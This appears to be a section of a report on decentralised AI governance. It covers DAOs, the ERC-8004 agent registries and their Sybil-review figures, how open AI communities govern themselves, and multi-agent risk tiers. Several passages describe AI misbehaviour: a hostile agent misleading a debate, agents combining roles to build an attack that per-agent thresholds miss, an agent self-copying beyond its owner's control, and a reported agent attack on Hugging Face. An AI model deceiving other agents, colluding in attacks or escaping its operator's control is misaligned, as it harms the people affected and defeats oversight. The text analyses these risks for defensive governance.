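*Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) argues that DAOs could support a bottom-up form of AI governance that better represents the people AI affects. It also cites supporters who believe DAOs could pool enough money and computing power to compete with the largest AI companies. That would give more people a say over AI, but a pact between existing developers would not cover the new ones.

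*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of the field, describes ETHOS, a proposed framework that would sort AI agents into four risk classes, from minimal to unacceptable, and match oversight to the class. It would use non-transferable tokens and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. Someone would still have to decide which class an agent belongs in.

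The survey also covers experiments in which AI agents vote in DAOs, and their results closely matched those of human voters. AI agents could make up for low turnout, but if most token holders used the same model, one misleading proposal could mislead all of those agents.

The largest working example is ERC-8004, a set of public registries for AI agents that launched on Ethereum in January 2026. Agents from different organisations can use it to look one another up before doing business. One registry gives each agent an identity, and another records reviews from its customers. A third is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, but it was not yet in use by May. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the first two registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

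| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviewed agents with no valid review left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry forbids owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using another wallet. Xiong and colleagues estimate the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. Few reviews contained evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent.

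*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues from such evidence that these systems are meant to make specific claims auditable, and that people still need other reasons to trust an agent. For example, a blockchain can prove that a payment took place, but not that an agent did good work in return.

### How open AI communities govern themselves

Open AI communities have tried several ways of sharing control, and only some involve tokens. *Governing the Ungovernable* (Lozano Paredes, 2025) summarises a study that examined three of these communities, partly through Ostrom's design principles. Prime Intellect coordinates people around the world who contribute computing power to train models. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord, partly in response to OpenAI's decision not to publish GPT-3. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, hosts hundreds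 of thousands of models. The table arranges the study's descriptions of these communities under three of the principles.

| Principle | Prime Intellect | EleutherAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Contributors of computing power and token holders | No formal membership | Company staff and anyone who uses the platform |
| A say in the rules | Token-weighted votes, with rules written into smart contracts | Informal norms, with no constitution | The company sets policy, and users influence it through discussion |
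| Monitoring | Software verifies contributions | Research takes place in public, so anyone can notice a mistake | Users help to moderate and to document models |

Lozano Paredes concludes that private, decentralised governance can complement state regulation or even replace it, though he adds that these communities "aren't solving the governance problem". His cases are better evidence that it can complement regulation than that it can replace it. They show that volunteers can organise serious research and that users can help to run a large platform, but they don't show that such a community could withhold a dangerous model that its members wanted to release.

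EleutherAI also shows that a well-governed community can work against wider restraint. Its members set out to reproduce a kind of model that another developer had kept closed, and they succeeded. A community can satisfy Ostrom's principles among its own members and still, as an outsider, undo a pact between companies.

### Agents from many organisations

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Australian government published in August 2026, divides deployments of AI agents into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

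| Tier | Example | Why agents can trust one another | Who can fix a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's agents process a claim together | The insurer knows every agent | The insurer |
| Federated governance | Several companies' agents trade in a marketplace with agreed rules | The rules bind every company | Each company, and whoever runs the marketplace |
| Open environment | A shopping agent deals with unknown sellers' agents on the internet | They have to verify each other's claims, or do without trust | Each company for its own agents, and nobody for the whole |

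Even in the first tier, agents that are safe individually may not form a safe system. Suppose one of the insurer's agents checks that a claim is complete and passes it on with the note "this claim is fine". A second agent, which is meant to check for fraud, skips the check because it treats the note as confirmation that the check has been done. A third treats requests from other agents as approved, so it pays the claim even though no agent has checked it for fraud. In one study that the framework cites, about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination of this kind. The insurer could reduce the danger by making its agents pass on a fixed form that includes the result of a fraud check.

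Agents can also mislead one another. In another experiment, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a group debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Agents built on the same model may share its blind spots. A group might also gain a dangerous ability that none of its members has alone. For example, one agent might find security flaws, another write the attack and a third rent the servers. A company that applies a capability threshold to one agent at a time would miss this.

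A company whose agents work in open environments has two options. It can restrict them to a few harmless actions, such as answering questions about its products, or it can let them do more and rely on infrastructure that many organisations maintain voluntarily. Most of that infrastructure does not exist yet, but it could do several useful things:

- Identity services could tie each agent to an accountable person or company, so that a thousand agents with one owner would not look like a thousand independent voices.
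- Publishers could sign the software tools that agents use, and registries could withdraw a tool after an attacker tampered with it.
- Companies could share reports of incidents, as they might through the warning systems described earlier.
- Platforms could agree on circuit breakers, rules for stopping activity on all of them when a failure spreads.

Let's Encrypt is a precedent for the first of these. This free, automated service issues the certificates that browsers use to check they have reached the right website, and its use became nearly universal. No comparable issuer exists for agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

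Voluntary infrastructure protects its users from one another's mistakes, and from outsiders if users refuse to deal with unverified agents. It cannot make a malicious operator register. It also cannot shut down an agent that has copied itself to servers its owner does not control, because no one has authority over every server.

### Which AI risks these tools suit

Smart contracts and token votes work best when the software can observe the relevant fact, people can state the rule precisely in advance, and a mistake does limited damage. A few AI governance tasks fit this description, but many are very different.

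| Task | How well it suits the tools |
|---|---|
| Limiting what an agent can spend | Well, as long as all the agent's money is on the blockchain |
| Proving that a company has not altered an old safety policy | Well, because the company can record a digital fingerprint of the text that changes if anyone edits it |
| Holding deposits for a pact between developers | Partly, because people must judge whether a member broke its promise |
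| Rating unknown agents | Poorly, until reviewers have to prove who they are |
| Deciding whether a model is safe to release | Very poorly, because votes are for sale and few voters can judge the evidence |
| Recovering stolen or published weights | Not at all, because copies run on ordinary computers |

The first two tasks are useful, but a bank can also limit spending and a public archive can preserve documents. A blockchain adds most when the parties do not trust any bank or archive, which is more likely between rival countries than between American companies. A blockchain would suit confidential test results less well, because a zero-knowledge proof could show that a company calculated a score correctly without revealing the test, but could not show that the company had tried hard to find the model's dangerous abilities.

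Token votes are least suitable for the decisions with the highest stakes. In the earlier example, the attacker would never spend more than the $80 million in the treasury. A developer that expected to earn $1 billion from an early release could spend far more to win a vote on whether its model was safe. A small group of companies whose identities are known could avoid this danger by giving each member one vote that it cannot sell, but the group would then be an ordinary committee with little need for tokens.

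Mistakes would also be much harder to reverse. Ethereum's users could undo the theft from The DAO because the stolen money existed only as entries in a record they maintained together, but they could not have recalled an open-weight model in the same way.
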